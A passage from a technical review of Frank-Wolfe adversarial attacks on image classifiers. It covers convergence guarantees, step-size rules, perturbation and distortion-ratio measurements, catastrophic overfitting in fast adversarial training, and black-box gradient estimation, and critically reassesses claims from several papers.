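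Buzaglo and Kornowski also prove the first lower bound for the ordinary gap when gradients are noisy. Even for smooth functions, the number of gradients must grow as 1/τ⁴. This bound applies to an attacker whose target adds random noise to its inputs, but not to a white-box attacker on a fixed network, who has exact gradients.

### Choosing the step size

The step size in Chen and colleagues' theorem depends on L, D, T and h₀. The attacker knows D and chooses T, but doesn't know L for a real network. In a targeted attack, the starting loss f(x₀) is an upper bound on h₀, because cross-entropy cannot be negative. An untargeted attack has no such bound, because its f is the negative of a loss that can grow indefinitely.

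Chen and colleagues used fixed step sizes in their experiments instead. With a fixed γ, the guarantee on the average gap is h₀/(γT) + γC_β LD²/2, and the second term does not shrink however long the attack runs. With their ImageNet settings, this term is about 2,800 times L. Unless L is tiny, the theorem therefore guarantees almost nothing about the attack they ran.

A step size that decreases as 1/√(t + 1) avoids the problem and requires no constants. Braun and colleagues note that it gives a bound similar to the adaptive rule's. *Boosted Stochastic Frank-Wolfe for Constrained Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) uses the same schedule for a related algorithm and again obtains a 1/√t rate.

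Other methods estimate L as they run. *Linearly Convergent Frank-Wolfe with Backtracking Line-Search* (2018) tests whether the loss falls by as much as the current estimate implies. If it does, the algorithm lowers the estimate, typically by a tenth. Otherwise, it doubles the estimate and tries a shorter step. Khademi and Silveti-Falls (2025), in *Adaptive Conditional Gradient Descent*, point out that when the loss flattens out, the estimate needs more than 40 steps at this rate to fall from 100 to 1. That would be far too slow for an attack that finishes in five steps.

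Khademi and Silveti-Falls compute a new estimate of L at each step by dividing the change in the gradient between the last two iterates by the distance between them, then correct it by backtracking if necessary. On a convex regression problem with 10,000 unknowns, two versions of their method converged in 331 and 343 steps, while the older backtracking rule took 407. Neither the schedule 2/(t + 2) nor the standard formula using the true L converged within 3,000 steps. A regression problem with one known optimum is very different from a neural network, so these results are at best a reason to try the method on attacks.

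Backtracking can require several evaluations of the loss per step. Giang-Tran, Shafiee and Ho-Nguyen (2026), in *Auto-Conditioned Frank-Wolfe Algorithms*, limit this to one evaluation. Their method compares the loss at a trial point with the linear prediction, uses the difference to compute a new estimate of L, and ends the iteration even if it rejects the trial point. They prove convergence to stationary points for non-convex functions.

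These methods can be run without knowing L, but their proofs still require a finite L to exist. The worst-case rate has not improved either. Khademi and Silveti-Falls's bound for non-convex functions is still proportional to 1/√T and contains L and D. An attacker could still use these methods to choose a sensible step size for each image without a grid search.

### The size of the bound

The diameter D in these bounds is a Euclidean distance. Opposite corners of an L∞ ball differ by 2ε in every coordinate, so D = 2ε√d, which grows with image size. For 299 × 299 ImageNet photographs with three colour channels, d is 268,203, and at Chen and colleagues' ε of 0.05, D is about 52. The number of steps needed for a given guarantee grows in proportion to D², and therefore to d.

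The table shows how many steps it takes to guarantee a gap of 0.1 if h₀ and L are both 1. Those values are only illustrative, and the true ones vary with the image and the model.

| Threat set | D | Steps without momentum | Steps with β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2, ε = 0.5 | 1 | 200 | 4,200 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞, ε = 8/255 | 3.5 | 2,400 | 51,000 |
| MNIST, L∞, ε = 0.3 | 16.8 | 56,000 | 1.2 million |
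| ImageNet, L∞, ε = 0.05 | 52 | 540,000 | 11 million |

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the ImageNet attack succeeded after 4.8 steps on average. The convergence theorem does not explain this speed, because an attack can stop at the first misclassified input, which it usually finds long before the Frank-Wolfe gap is small.

Lacoste-Julien's analysis permits any norm. In the L∞ norm, the diameter is only 2ε, or 0.1 for the ImageNet attack. But L must then limit how much the gradient changes in the L1 norm, and this L can be up to d times as large as the Euclidean one. In the worst case, the larger L exactly cancels the benefit of the smaller diameter. The L∞ version could still give a much better bound for a particular network, but finding out would require measuring L for that network.

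The theorem bounds the smallest gap among the iterates, but the attack returns the last iterate, whose gap may be larger. The sum in Chen and colleagues' proof runs from the starting point to the second-last iterate, so it doesn't include the output, although their theorem counts the iterates from 1 to T. An attacker could record the gap at each step and return the iterate where it was smallest. In practice it makes more sense to return the first misclassified input or, if there is none, the iterate with the lowest f.

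### Small gaps and correct labels

Even a gap of zero does not imply that the classifier is wrong. If a model is robust to every perturbation in the threat set, the attack still converges to a stationary point, which the model classifies correctly. Stationary points also include saddle points and local maxima of f.

A more troubling case is one where the gap is tiny and an adversarial example is easy to find. Consider a linear classifier with two classes, where the margin m is the score of the true class minus the score of the other. The classifier is right when m is positive. An untargeted attack with cross-entropy has f = −log(1 + e^(−m)), whose slope with respect to m is 1/(1 + eᵐ). Suppose that m starts at 20 and that the threat set allows the attacker to lower it by 30, to −10. The gap is the slope multiplied by the remaining decrease in m:

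| Margin m | Gap | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (start) | 0.00000006 | right |
| 5 | 0.1 | right |
| −1 | 6.6 | wrong |
| −10 (limit) | 0 | wrong |

By this measure, the original input is almost stationary, yet a single FGSM step makes the classifier fail. The gap rises as the attack succeeds and falls only near the end. This happens because the loss is nearly flat where the classifier is very confident. If the attacker instead minimizes the cross-entropy of the other class, the starting gap is about 30, even though the classifier, threat set and best perturbation are unchanged.

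A Frank-Wolfe attack that takes full steps on the L∞ ball would still succeed here, because it uses only the signs of the gradient. But an attack that stops when the gap is small, or sets its step size from the gap as Lacoste-Julien's rule does, would hardly move from its starting point.

### The guarantee for projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent has a guarantee of the same order. Its usual measure of progress is the gradient mapping, which is the distance that one projected step moves the iterate, divided by the step size. Without constraints, this is the norm of the gradient. Lacoste-Julien cites a result by Ghadimi and colleagues that, with a step size of 1/L, the smallest gradient mapping after T steps is at most √(2h₀L/T).

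This bound and the Frank-Wolfe bound limit different quantities, so the absence of D here doesn't by itself make this one better. The gap is a decrease in the loss, and the gradient mapping is a slope, so comparing them means multiplying the slope by a distance. A lemma of Buzaglo and Kornowski does this by bounding the gap by D times a slope-like measure of how far the negative gradient is from pointing straight out of the threat set. At the end of a projected step of length 1/L, that measure is at most twice the gradient mapping. So the gap at the end of the best step is at most 2√(2h₀LD²/T), which is twice the basic Frank-Wolfe bound and less than half the bound with momentum at β = 0.9.

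Neither Frank-Wolfe nor PGD has a meaningful advantage in theory, but this comparison covers only the Euclidean form of PGD. The signed form that attackers use takes steps of the same length however small the gradient is, so it can keep jumping back and forth around a stationary point. Experiments on robust models can address whether the two attacks end up at the same points in practice.

### Using the gap to measure PGD

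The gap is also useful outside Frank-Wolfe attacks, since anyone can compute it at any point from a gradient and a perturbation. In *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019) used it to check how well PGD solves the inner problem of adversarial training. They call it the First-Order Stationary Condition (FOSC) and define it for maximizing the classifier's loss, which gives the same number as the gap for minimizing f.

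They trained an 8-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 against 10-step PGD with ε = 8/255, and attacked the test images in the same way. They then sorted the resulting examples into 20 groups by their gap, from 0 to 0.1. As the gap fell, the network's accuracy fell roughly linearly and its loss rose. So on this robust model, small gaps tended to go with successful attacks. Flat losses like those in the linear example would have the opposite effect, so they cannot have dominated here.

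Wang and colleagues also followed 20 random examples through the attack. The gap of each fell steadily towards zero, while the losses levelled off at widely different values. The gap is therefore a better sign than the loss of whether PGD has finished. A loss of 2 might be the highest an attacker can reach on one image and only half the maximum on another, whereas a gap of zero means the same thing for every image.

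The gap also distinguished between training runs with different PGD step sizes, whose loss distributions were almost identical. The most robust networks came from steps of ε/2 or ε/4, and their training examples had gaps closest to zero. Increasing the number of steps from 10 to 40, with steps of ε/6, changed neither the gaps nor the robustness by much.

Early in training, however, small gaps seemed to do harm. Replacing PGD with the much weaker FGSM for the first 20 epochs (passes through the training data) made the final network more robust. It also raised the share of late training examples with a gap below 0.1 from under 30% to over 35%. This led Wang and colleagues to a schedule that tightens the attack as training proceeds. In epoch t, PGD stops working on an image as soon as its gap is no larger than

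cₜ = max(c_max − t·c_max/T′, 0).

The CIFAR-10 experiments set c_max to 0.5 and T′ to 100, out of 120 epochs. The threshold is therefore 0.25 at epoch 50 and zero from epoch 100 on, when PGD almost always runs its full 10 steps. The table compares this dynamic schedule with ordinary PGD training. The last column uses a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack adapted to the L∞ ball.

| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Under 20-step PGD | Under Carlini-Wagner |
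|---|---|---|---|
| 8-layer, standard | 66.31% | 40.02% | 36.33% |
| 8-layer, dynamic | 72.17% | 42.40% | 37.26% |
| WideResNet, standard | 87.3% | 45.8% | 46.8% |
| WideResNet, dynamic | 85.03% | 48.70% | 47.27% |

The gain on WideResNet, a much larger network, is 2.9 points under PGD but only 0.5 under the Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses a different loss. Part of the improvement may therefore be specific to PGD with cross-entropy, the attack used in training. The study also predates AutoAttack, under which the gains might have been smaller still.

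Wang and colleagues prove that training with this schedule converges, up to an error proportional to the gap remaining in the inner problem. They assume that the classifier's loss is strongly concave within each threat set, so that every image has a single worst perturbation and a small gap guarantees that PGD is close to it. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe the inner problem as typically non-concave. Without the assumption, a large gap still shows that PGD can increase the loss further, but a small gap doesn't rule out a worse perturbation elsewhere in the threat set.

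## The size of the perturbation and what it reveals about the model

Convergence theory gives neither attack a meaningful advantage, but Chen and colleagues also claimed that Frank-Wolfe has a practical advantage because it stays further inside the threat set than PGD and so fools classifiers with smaller perturbations. Their ImageNet results seem to support this, but the difference comes mostly from how far each attack could move before it stopped. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts later measured perturbations differently and got a more informative number, which reflects how much the gradient changes during the attack.

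### The evidence for smaller perturbations

Chen and colleagues ran targeted attacks on undefended classifiers for MNIST and ImageNet and stopped each attack as soon as the model gave the target label. They compared Frank-Wolfe with PGD and with MI-FGSM, an iterated FGSM with momentum. On ImageNet, all three succeeded every time. The perturbation sizes below are L∞ norms.

| Dataset | ε | Frank-Wolfe | PGD |
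|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.05 | 0.019 | 0.049 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.256 | 0.277 |

On ImageNet, the Frank-Wolfe perturbations were 61% smaller, and the attack needed 4.8 steps on average compared with 8.7 for PGD. On MNIST they were only 8% smaller.

Simple arithmetic predicts the ImageNet figure without any reference to the network. As the weighted-average formula showed, t steps of constant size γ from x₀ can change a value by at most

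ε(1 − (1 − γ)ᵗ).

For the ImageNet attack, with γ = 0.1 and t = 4.8, this limit is 0.0198. Averaging over images that needed different numbers of steps can only lower it. The measured average of 0.019 is close to the limit, which is unsurprising because the perturbation reaches the limit if the attack pushes just one of an image's 268,203 values in the same direction at every step. The perturbation size therefore reflects little more than the number of steps the attack took.

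PGD moved each value by 0.03 per step, so two steps in the same direction take a value to the boundary at 0.05. An attack that runs for eight or nine steps will almost always move at least one value that far.

Chen and colleagues did not test PGD with steps as small as Frank-Wolfe's. The first Frank-Wolfe step on ImageNet changes each value by γε = 0.005, and the smallest PGD step in their grid search was 0.01. If PGD took steps of 0.004 and, like Frank-Wolfe, succeeded after an average of 4.8 steps, its average perturbation could not exceed 0.0192. We don't know whether it would succeed that quickly, but PGD's tuned step was six times as large as the first Frank-Wolfe step and it still took longer, which suggests that it was overshooting and that shorter steps might have helped.

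The MNIST settings were more evenly matched. With γ = 0.5, Frank-Wolfe can change a pixel value by up to 0.15, 0.225 and 0.2625 after one, two and three steps, while PGD with a step of 0.1 can change it by up to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The two attacks approach the boundary at similar speeds, and most of the difference in perturbation size disappears.

Perturbation size at a fixed ε is a strange way to compare attacks, because every point in the threat set is equally acceptable by definition, and an attacker who wants a smaller change can reduce ε. A fair test would measure the smallest ε at which each attack succeeds on each image, with PGD allowed to take short steps. It would also include attacks that minimize the perturbation directly, such as FAB and the Carlini and Wagner attack.

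Chen and colleagues came close to running this test in an earlier version of their paper, and PGD produced the smallest perturbations. They took 500 ImageNet photographs that Inception V3, an undefended network, classified correctly, picked a random target label for each, and searched for the best ε for each attack.

| Attack | L∞ size | Time per image | L2 size | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
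| Frank-Wolfe | 0.0034 | 13.7 s | 0.85 | 50.6 s |
| PGD | 0.0027 | 39.1 s | 0.74 | 143.2 s |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.0071 | 745.2 s | 0.57 | 169.9 s |

PGD's perturbations were about 21% smaller than Frank-Wolfe's under the L∞ norm and 13% smaller under L2. Frank-Wolfe was almost three times as fast, and the paper at that stage emphasized its speed and described its perturbations as "moderate". This version of the attack differed somewhat from the one tested later. It had no momentum, and its linear step could aim at a ball somewhat larger than the threat set, with a projection afterwards. Still, both L∞ averages were below 1/255, or one brightness level, so both attacks' perturbations in the later comparison at ε = 0.05 were probably several times larger than necessary.

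A different step schedule removes the effect. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts ran 20-step Frank-Wolfe attacks with a first step size of 1, and the perturbations had nearly the maximum L∞ size on both undefended and robust models. Short steps and early stopping keep perturbations well inside the L∞ ball, which Frank-Wolfe alone does not guarantee.

*Meta Policy Switching for Secure UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Airspace* (2025), which uses Frank-Wolfe to attack a drone's navigation policy, still credits the absence of projection with "improved distortion characteristics", although the evidence no longer supports this claim. Korotkova and Katrutsa did not retest it. They measured accuracy, running time and the number of changed values, but did not compare perturbation sizes at equal success rates.

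### The distortion ratio

"Distortion" has a different meaning in Tsiligkaridis and Roberts's paper. They take a perturbation from an L∞ attack and measure its L2 norm, as a share of the largest L2 norm that the L∞ ball allows:

distortion ratio = ‖δ‖₂ / (ε√d).

The distortion ratio is the root-mean-square change per value, divided by ε. It equals 1 only when every value has moved by the full ε, which puts the perturbation at a corner of the cube. A perturbation can have the maximum L∞ size and still have a tiny distortion ratio. If one value of a CIFAR-10 image moves by ε and the other 3,071 don't change, the ratio is 1/√3072, or about 0.018.

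For a Frank-Wolfe attack, the ratio depends only on the weights of the steps and on how often the gradient's signs change. The derivation starts from the weighted-average formula δ = Σwₜsₜ, where sₜ is the corner that the linear step returns at step t. Let pᵢⱼ be the share of coordinates in which the corners sᵢ and sⱼ have opposite signs. Each coordinate adds ε² to their inner product if the signs agree and subtracts ε² if they differ, so

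⟨sᵢ, sⱼ⟩ = ε²d(1 − 2pᵢⱼ).

The squared L2 norm of δ is the sum of wᵢwⱼ⟨sᵢ, sⱼ⟩ over all i and j. Since the weights add up to 1 and pᵢᵢ is zero, this becomes

‖δ‖₂² = ε²d(1 − 4Σwᵢwⱼpᵢⱼ), summing over pairs with i < j.

Dividing by ε²d and taking the square root gives

distortion ratio = √(1 − 4Σwᵢwⱼpᵢⱼ).

This is Tsiligkaridis and Roberts's Theorem 1, which they state using the angles between the sign vectors. It assumes that the starting point has zero weight, no gradient entry is zero, and pixel limits do not interfere.

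With two steps there is only one pair of corners. The attack goes to the FGSM point, computes a second gradient there, and moves a fraction γ of the way to the second corner. If a share p of the signs changed, then

distortion ratio = √(1 − 4γ(1 − γ)p).

When γ = 1/2, a value whose sign changed ends up halfway between its two limits, which is where it started, and every other value stays at its limit. The ratio is therefore √(1 − p).

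| Signs that change | Ratio, γ = 1/2 | Ratio, γ = 2/3 (standard schedule) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 30% | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.33 |

PGD has no equivalent formula, and Tsiligkaridis and Roberts point out that a large enough step trivially maximizes its ratio. If the signed step α is at least 2ε, every step moves every value to one of its limits. PGD then moves between corners of the allowed region, and its ratio is 1 however erratic the gradient is.

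### Standard and robust models

Tsiligkaridis and Roberts computed the ratio for 20-step attacks on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. They trained one model of each of three network architectures in the ordinary way and another with 10-step PGD. For all three architectures, the PGD-trained model had a ratio close to 1, and the ordinary model had a clearly lower one. If the signs were random at every step, a 20-step attack with the standard schedule would have a ratio of about 0.26.

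A ratio close to 1 suggests that the signs of a robust model's gradient mostly stay the same along the attack's path. Adversarial training thus appears to straighten the loss, at least in the directions that the attack explores. (How this affects a comparison between Frank-Wolfe and PGD is a matter for the experiments on robust models.)

However, a high ratio does not prove that a model is robust. A linear classifier with two classes has a gradient that points in the same direction everywhere, so the ratio is exactly 1, yet it can be extremely fragile. Korotkova and Katrutsa attacked a linear model with ten classes, where the gradient can turn slightly, and FGSM with ε = 0.1 cut its accuracy on MNIST from 92.68% to 0.44%. The ratio measures how consistent the gradient is. It can separate robust networks from ordinary ones because ordinary deep networks tend to have erratic gradients, a tendency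 the theorem does not establish.

Tsiligkaridis and Roberts also draw a practical conclusion from the ratio, namely that extra attack steps achieve little when it is high. Their Theorem 2 considers an attack of K steps whose ratio is at least √(1 − η), so that η is small when the ratio is close to 1. It states that the final perturbation is within

√(K − 1) · √η · ε√d

of the FGSM perturbation in L2 distance. A high ratio would then mean that the whole attack had ended up near its first step.

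This bound is wrong for the step sizes they use. The proof needs the first step to have at least as much weight as each later one, but it has less under their schedule. Suppose that in a 10-step attack with the standard schedule, the last nine gradients all have the same signs and the first differs from them on 30% of the signs. The first step has a weight of only 1/55, so the disagreement barely lowers the ratio, which is 0.99. By the theorem, the final perturbation should be within 0.44ε√d of the FGSM perturbation. The actual distance is 1.08ε√d, because 30% of the values end up close to the limit opposite their FGSM value.

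The bound holds if √(K − 1) is replaced with √((1 − w₀)/w₀), where w₀ is the weight of the first step. For ten steps this factor is 7.3 instead of 3, and the ratio would have to exceed 0.999 to guarantee a distance below about 0.3ε√d. A high ratio over many steps therefore shows that the later gradients agree with each other, but it is weak evidence that the first gradient agrees with them.

A two-step attack largely avoids the problem, because its first step has a weight of 1/3. Its ratio determines the share of gradient signs that differ between the original image and the FGSM point. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts use this two-step version in their training method.

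### Catastrophic overfitting

Adversarial training with a multi-step attack is slow because each attack step needs a new gradient. Training with FGSM needs only one attack step, but it can fail suddenly. The network keeps resisting FGSM while its robustness to stronger attacks collapses, often to almost nothing. Wong, Rice and Kolter identified this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, in 2020. The network overfits to the attack, which is a separate problem from overfitting to the training images.

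The collapse is a general risk of training against a weak attack. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports it around epoch 13 of FGSM training on CIFAR-10, and also with a one-step version of DeepFool, an attack that moves inputs toward the nearest decision boundary. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026), three FGSM runs collapsed between epochs 19 and 21. Accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. Checkpoints every 25 batches showed that the fall took only 75 batches, while accuracy on clean images rose.

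One possible explanation is that FGSM always jumps the full distance to a corner of the threat set, so a network can resist it by classifying that corner correctly, even if it misclassifies points on the way there. Kim, Lee and Lee found that in such networks the loss can be higher partway along the line to the corner than at the corner itself. A multi-step attack can find those points.

When the loss bends this sharply, the gradient's signs should also change between x₀ and the FGSM point. A two-step Frank-Wolfe attack measures these sign changes. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts trained a network with FGSM for 30 epochs and tracked the ratio on 1,000 validation images. The ratios were high at epoch 15, when the network was most robust. They had begun to fall by about epoch 23 and clustered at low values after the collapse. In overfitted models, more than 30% of the signs always changed, compared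 with as few as 10% in more robust models.

The two-step attack revealed the collapse even though it fooled the network on only 16% of the images. The network would have seemed very robust from that success rate alone. Pan got a similarly misleading result with a weak version of PGD. Against three steps of 2/255, the collapsed network had an accuracy of 86%, an increase, but ten steps destroyed its accuracy.

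Gradient alignment, a related signal, compares the direction of the gradient at an image with its direction at a random point nearby. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had used it to stabilize FGSM training. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts compared it with the Frank-Wolfe ratio on 1,024 images and found that both separated the collapsed network from the healthy one, gradient alignment perhaps slightly more clearly. The Frank-Wolfe ratio is therefore a good detector of catastrophic overfitting, but probably not the only good one.

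Either signal gives less warning when the collapse is faster. In Tsiligkaridis and Roberts's run, the transition took several epochs. Pan tracked a similar measure, the angle between the training attack's direction and PGD's, and saw it deteriorate over only 200 to 300 batches before robustness fell. An epoch in that experiment has about 383 batches, so the network could pass a check at the start of one epoch and collapse before the next check.

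### Adaptive Frank-Wolfe training

Tsiligkaridis and Roberts turned the two-step ratio into a rule for deciding how strong the training attack should be. It works as follows:

1. Train on the first few batches of each epoch with a two-step Frank-Wolfe attack, and record the average distortion ratio.
2. If the average is above a threshold r, halve the number of attack steps that the previous epoch used, rounding down but keeping at least one.
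3. Otherwise, add two steps, up to a maximum.
4. Use that number of steps for the rest of the epoch.

An epoch that used eight steps would thus be followed by one with four steps if the ratio was high and ten if it was low. The rule uses little computation while gradients are consistent and strengthens the attack when they are not. The paper's Theorem 3 supports this by bounding how much the training update changes when the attack uses fewer steps. The bound assumes a smooth loss and relies on Theorem 2, so for a single step it has the same faulty constant. The case for the method therefore rests on its empirical results.

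The threshold controls the trade-off between time and robustness. In five runs, high thresholds steadily raised the number of attack steps to the maximum of 15, while very low ones mostly led to single-step attacks. With the best thresholds, training started with a few steps and added some later, as the ratio gradually fell. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that weak attacks do no harm early in training and may even help.

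The table shows results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. All the networks were pretrained as ordinary classifiers and then adversarially trained for 30 epochs.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-step PGD | 82.31% | 45.38% | 49.8 |
| 5-step PGD | 82.46% | 45.46% | 28.3 |
| 2-step PGD | 83.42% | 44.12% | 15.3 |
| Adaptive Frank-Wolfe, r = 0.900 | 82.34% | 45.09% | 16.9 |
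| Adaptive Frank-Wolfe, r = 0.865 | 83.31% | 41.80% | 11.5 |
| FGSM with random starts | 78.38% | 35.97% | 11.1 |

With the higher threshold, the adaptive method came within 0.3 points of 10-step PGD's robustness in a third of the time. But 10-step PGD is a weak baseline for speed, because five steps gave the same robustness in 28.3 minutes. The closest comparison is 2-step PGD, which was 1.6 minutes faster and one point less robust. Each extra PGD step added about 4.3 minutes, so the adaptive run's 16.9 minutes are equal to an average of about 2.4 steps. The improvement for that amount of time looks real but small, and selection may explain part of it, since Tsiligkaridis and Roberts tried 15 thresholds and the table reports the ends of the resulting performance curve.

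The advantage over single-step training is much clearer. The faster adaptive run took about as long as FGSM with random starts and was almost six points more robust.

On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the adaptive method had no advantage over 2-step PGD. It reached 21.64% accuracy under AutoAttack in 15.1 minutes, compared with 21.99% in 15.3 minutes for 2-step PGD. It did best on CIFAR-10 with the perturbation limit doubled to 16/255, where its accuracy under 50-step PGD was 29.57%, compared with 24.76% for 2-step PGD training and 31.29% for 10-step PGD training. A larger limit lets the gradient change more between steps, so knowing when to add steps should matter more.

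Tsiligkaridis and Roberts also tried two datasets with larger images. The adaptive method beat its competitors in almost every comparison on photographs of skin lesions, but its lead was much smaller on pictures of ten dog breeds. They tested these models only with PGD, so the results are weaker evidence than those with AutoAttack.

The savings come from varying the number of steps. When Tsiligkaridis and Roberts replaced PGD with Frank-Wolfe and kept the number of steps fixed, the two kinds of training took similar times and gave similar robustness at every number of steps they tried, from one to ten. The rule could probably work with PGD too, since a trainer could run the two-step Frank-Wolfe check on a few batches and then use PGD for the rest of the epoch.

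### Later work on fast training

Research on fast adversarial training has since moved in other directions. *SORA* (2026) groups the remedies for catastrophic overfitting, including methods that add random noise to the attack and methods that adapt its step size. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compares more than twenty methods using the same networks and training settings, but it does not include adaptive Frank-Wolfe training and so does not test the 2022 results.

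It shows how much the standard has risen. The table lists some of its CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255. NuAT and LIET are single-step methods that add terms to the training loss or change the information available to the attack. Weight averaging means evaluating the network with a running average of its weights taken during training.

| Training method | Under AutoAttack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 44.33% | 116 |
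| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% | 117 |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 49 |
| LIET | 49.99% | 43 |

These figures are not directly comparable with Tsiligkaridis and Roberts's, because Pan and Yao trained for 100 epochs and also used other techniques. But within the benchmark, weight averaging added six points to PGD training with almost no extra computation. That is far more than the one point by which adaptive Frank-Wolfe beat 2-step PGD.

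Pan also found a simpler response to catastrophic overfitting, which is to reset the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under 10-step PGD drops more than 8 points below its best value. This works because the average changes slowly and, with a suitable training loss, stays robust while the current weights collapse. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without this rule, and none of four did with it. The four runs with the rule had an average accuracy of 50.45% under AutoAttack.

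Pan's rule needs no separate detector, because the training procedure already runs 10-step PGD on 1,000 validation images after every epoch to choose the best checkpoint. Where that is standard practice, a fast two-step check saves little computation. The check might still help detect failures that PGD misses. In one of Pan's runs, the network kept a high validation accuracy under 10-step PGD while its robustness on the test set collapsed, and Pan knew of no validation measure that would have detected the collapse.

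## Black-box attacks with estimated gradients

A black-box attacker has to estimate the gradient from the model's class scores. This takes many queries, so the attacker mainly needs to limit queries rather than steps. On ImageNet, the black-box version of Chen and colleagues' Frank-Wolfe attack needed 43% fewer queries than a PGD-based attack. Momentum and tuning probably account for much of the difference, because both attacks use only the signs of the estimated gradient.

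### Estimating a gradient from scores

To measure the slope of the attack loss in a direction u, the attacker queries the model at x + μu and x − μu, where μ is a small number, and computes

s = [f(x + μu) − f(x − μu)] / (2μ).

The result is close to ⟨∇f(x), u⟩. Using two points on opposite sides of x cancels most of the error from curvature. A one-sided difference between f(x + μu) and f(x) keeps that error but needs about half as many queries, because f(x) can be reused for every direction.

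An attacker could measure the slope for one pixel value at a time. That recovers almost the whole gradient but takes 2d queries, or 536,406 for a single ImageNet photograph at the size Chen and colleagues used. Random directions are a cheaper substitute. With b directions u₁, …, u_b and measured slopes s₁, …, s_b, the two usual estimates are

sphere: q = (d/b) Σ sᵢuᵢ, where each uᵢ is a random vector of length 1;

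Gaussian: q = (1/b) Σ sᵢuᵢ, where every entry of uᵢ is an independent standard normal number.

The sphere formula needs the factor d because a random unit vector captures, on average, only 1/d of the gradient's squared length. A Gaussian vector has an average squared length of d, so the Gaussian formula doesn't need the extra factor.

Take the gradient from the earlier examples, (2, −1.2, 0.9), and suppose that the loss is 3 at x₀ and linear around it. With μ = 0.15, two directions from the sphere give these measurements:

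| Direction u | f(x₀ + μu) | f(x₀ − μu) | Slope s | 3su |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) | 3.35 | 2.65 | 2.33 | (4.67, −2.33, 4.67) |
| (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) | 3.035 | 2.965 | 0.23 | (0.47, 0.47, −0.23) |

The average of the last column is (2.57, −0.93, 2.22). Its magnitudes are rough, but all three signs are right, so the linear step on the L∞ ball returns the same corner as it would with the true gradient. The estimate from the lower row alone has two wrong signs. With ε = 0.5, it leads to the corner (−0.5, −0.5, 0.5), where the loss is 0.05 higher than at x₀ instead of 2.05 lower, as it is at the correct corner.

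### Bias and variance

Bias is the smaller problem. As Chen, Liu and colleagues (2019) explain in *ZO-AdaMM*, the average of the sphere estimate over all directions is the gradient of a smoothed loss, whose value at x is the mean of f over a ball of radius μ around x. For L-smooth f, the Frank-Wolfe paper bounds the distance between this gradient and the true one by μLd/2. A much smaller bound, μL, holds because the smoothed gradient is an average of gradients at points within μ of x, each of which differs from ∇f(x) by at most μL. For the ImageNet attack, with μ = 0.01, the two bounds are 1,341L and 0.01L.

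Variance is much more serious. If the loss is linear near x, the expected squared error of the estimate is

(d − 1)‖∇f(x)‖²/b for the sphere and (d + 1)‖∇f(x)‖²/b for Gaussian directions.

With 25 directions on ImageNet, the estimation error is typically about 100 times as long as the true gradient. The lemma in the Frank-Wolfe paper has the same dependence on d/b, plus a curvature term.

Sphere and Gaussian directions have almost the same variance, but they probe the model at very different distances. Chen and colleagues list μ = 0.01 for both. A sphere direction spreads that distance over 268,203 values, so a typical value changes by 0.005 brightness levels, which a service that accepts only 8-bit images would round away. A Gaussian direction is about 518 times as long, so a typical value changes by 2.5 levels, which survives rounding.

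### Signs and momentum

On the L∞ ball, the linear step uses only the signs of the estimated gradient. If all entries of the true gradient have the same magnitude, the share of correct signs is Φ(√(b/d)) under a normal approximation, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The table gives this share for Chen and colleagues' 25 directions per step, and for an average of all the estimates from an attack of typical length, assuming that the gradient doesn't change during the attack.

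| Dataset | Directions | Cosine of angle to true gradient | Correct signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 25 (one step) | 0.18 | 57% |
| MNIST | 575 (23 steps) | 0.65 | 80% |
| ImageNet | 25 (one step) | 0.01 | 50.4% |
| ImageNet | 7,500 (300 steps) | 0.16 | 57% |

A single ImageNet estimate is therefore barely better than guessing the sign of each gradient entry at random. Moving to the corner it selects achieves 0.8% of the decrease that the linear approximation predicts for the correct corner. Averaging 300 estimates raises this to 13%. The entries of real gradients vary widely in magnitude, and the largest, which matter most, are also the most likely to have the right sign in the estimate.

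Momentum averages the gradient estimates across iterations. If the noise in each estimate is independent, the variance of the running average eventually falls to (1 − β)/(1 + β) of the variance of one estimate, or 1/199 for β = 0.99. However, the average lags behind the current gradient.

A Frank-Wolfe perturbation is already a weighted average of corners, so some noise would cancel even without momentum. But momentum averages the estimates before taking signs, which is safer than averaging the signs. For example, if the true slope for one pixel is 1, and the estimate is 4 with probability 0.4 and −1 with probability 0.6, then the estimate is right on average but its sign is wrong 60% of the time. An attack that averages signs would push this pixel the wrong way, however long it ran.

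### The black-box algorithm

The attack is the same as the white-box algorithm, except that it estimates the gradient at each step from b pairs of queries. After a grid search, Chen and colleagues used 25 pairs per step and a step size of 0.8/√t on both datasets, with β = 0.99 on MNIST and β = 0.999 on ImageNet.

The starting value of the average matters a lot when β is this high. The published algorithm initializes the average to a full gradient estimate at x₀. With β = 0.999, that estimate still has 74% of the weight after 300 steps. Unless later gradients were much larger, fewer than 1% of the signs would differ from those of the first estimate, and the attack would keep moving toward nearly the same, almost random corner. It should hardly ever succeed, since even with the exact gradient, FGSM reached the target label on only 1.2% of the same paper's ImageNet images.

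The experiments therefore probably started the average at zero, as *Towards Gradient Free and Projection Free Stochastic Optimization* (Sahu, Zaheer and Kar, 2018) does. The average is then too small at first, but the L∞ step does not depend on its scale, and all the early estimates have nearly equal weight.

### What the theorem covers

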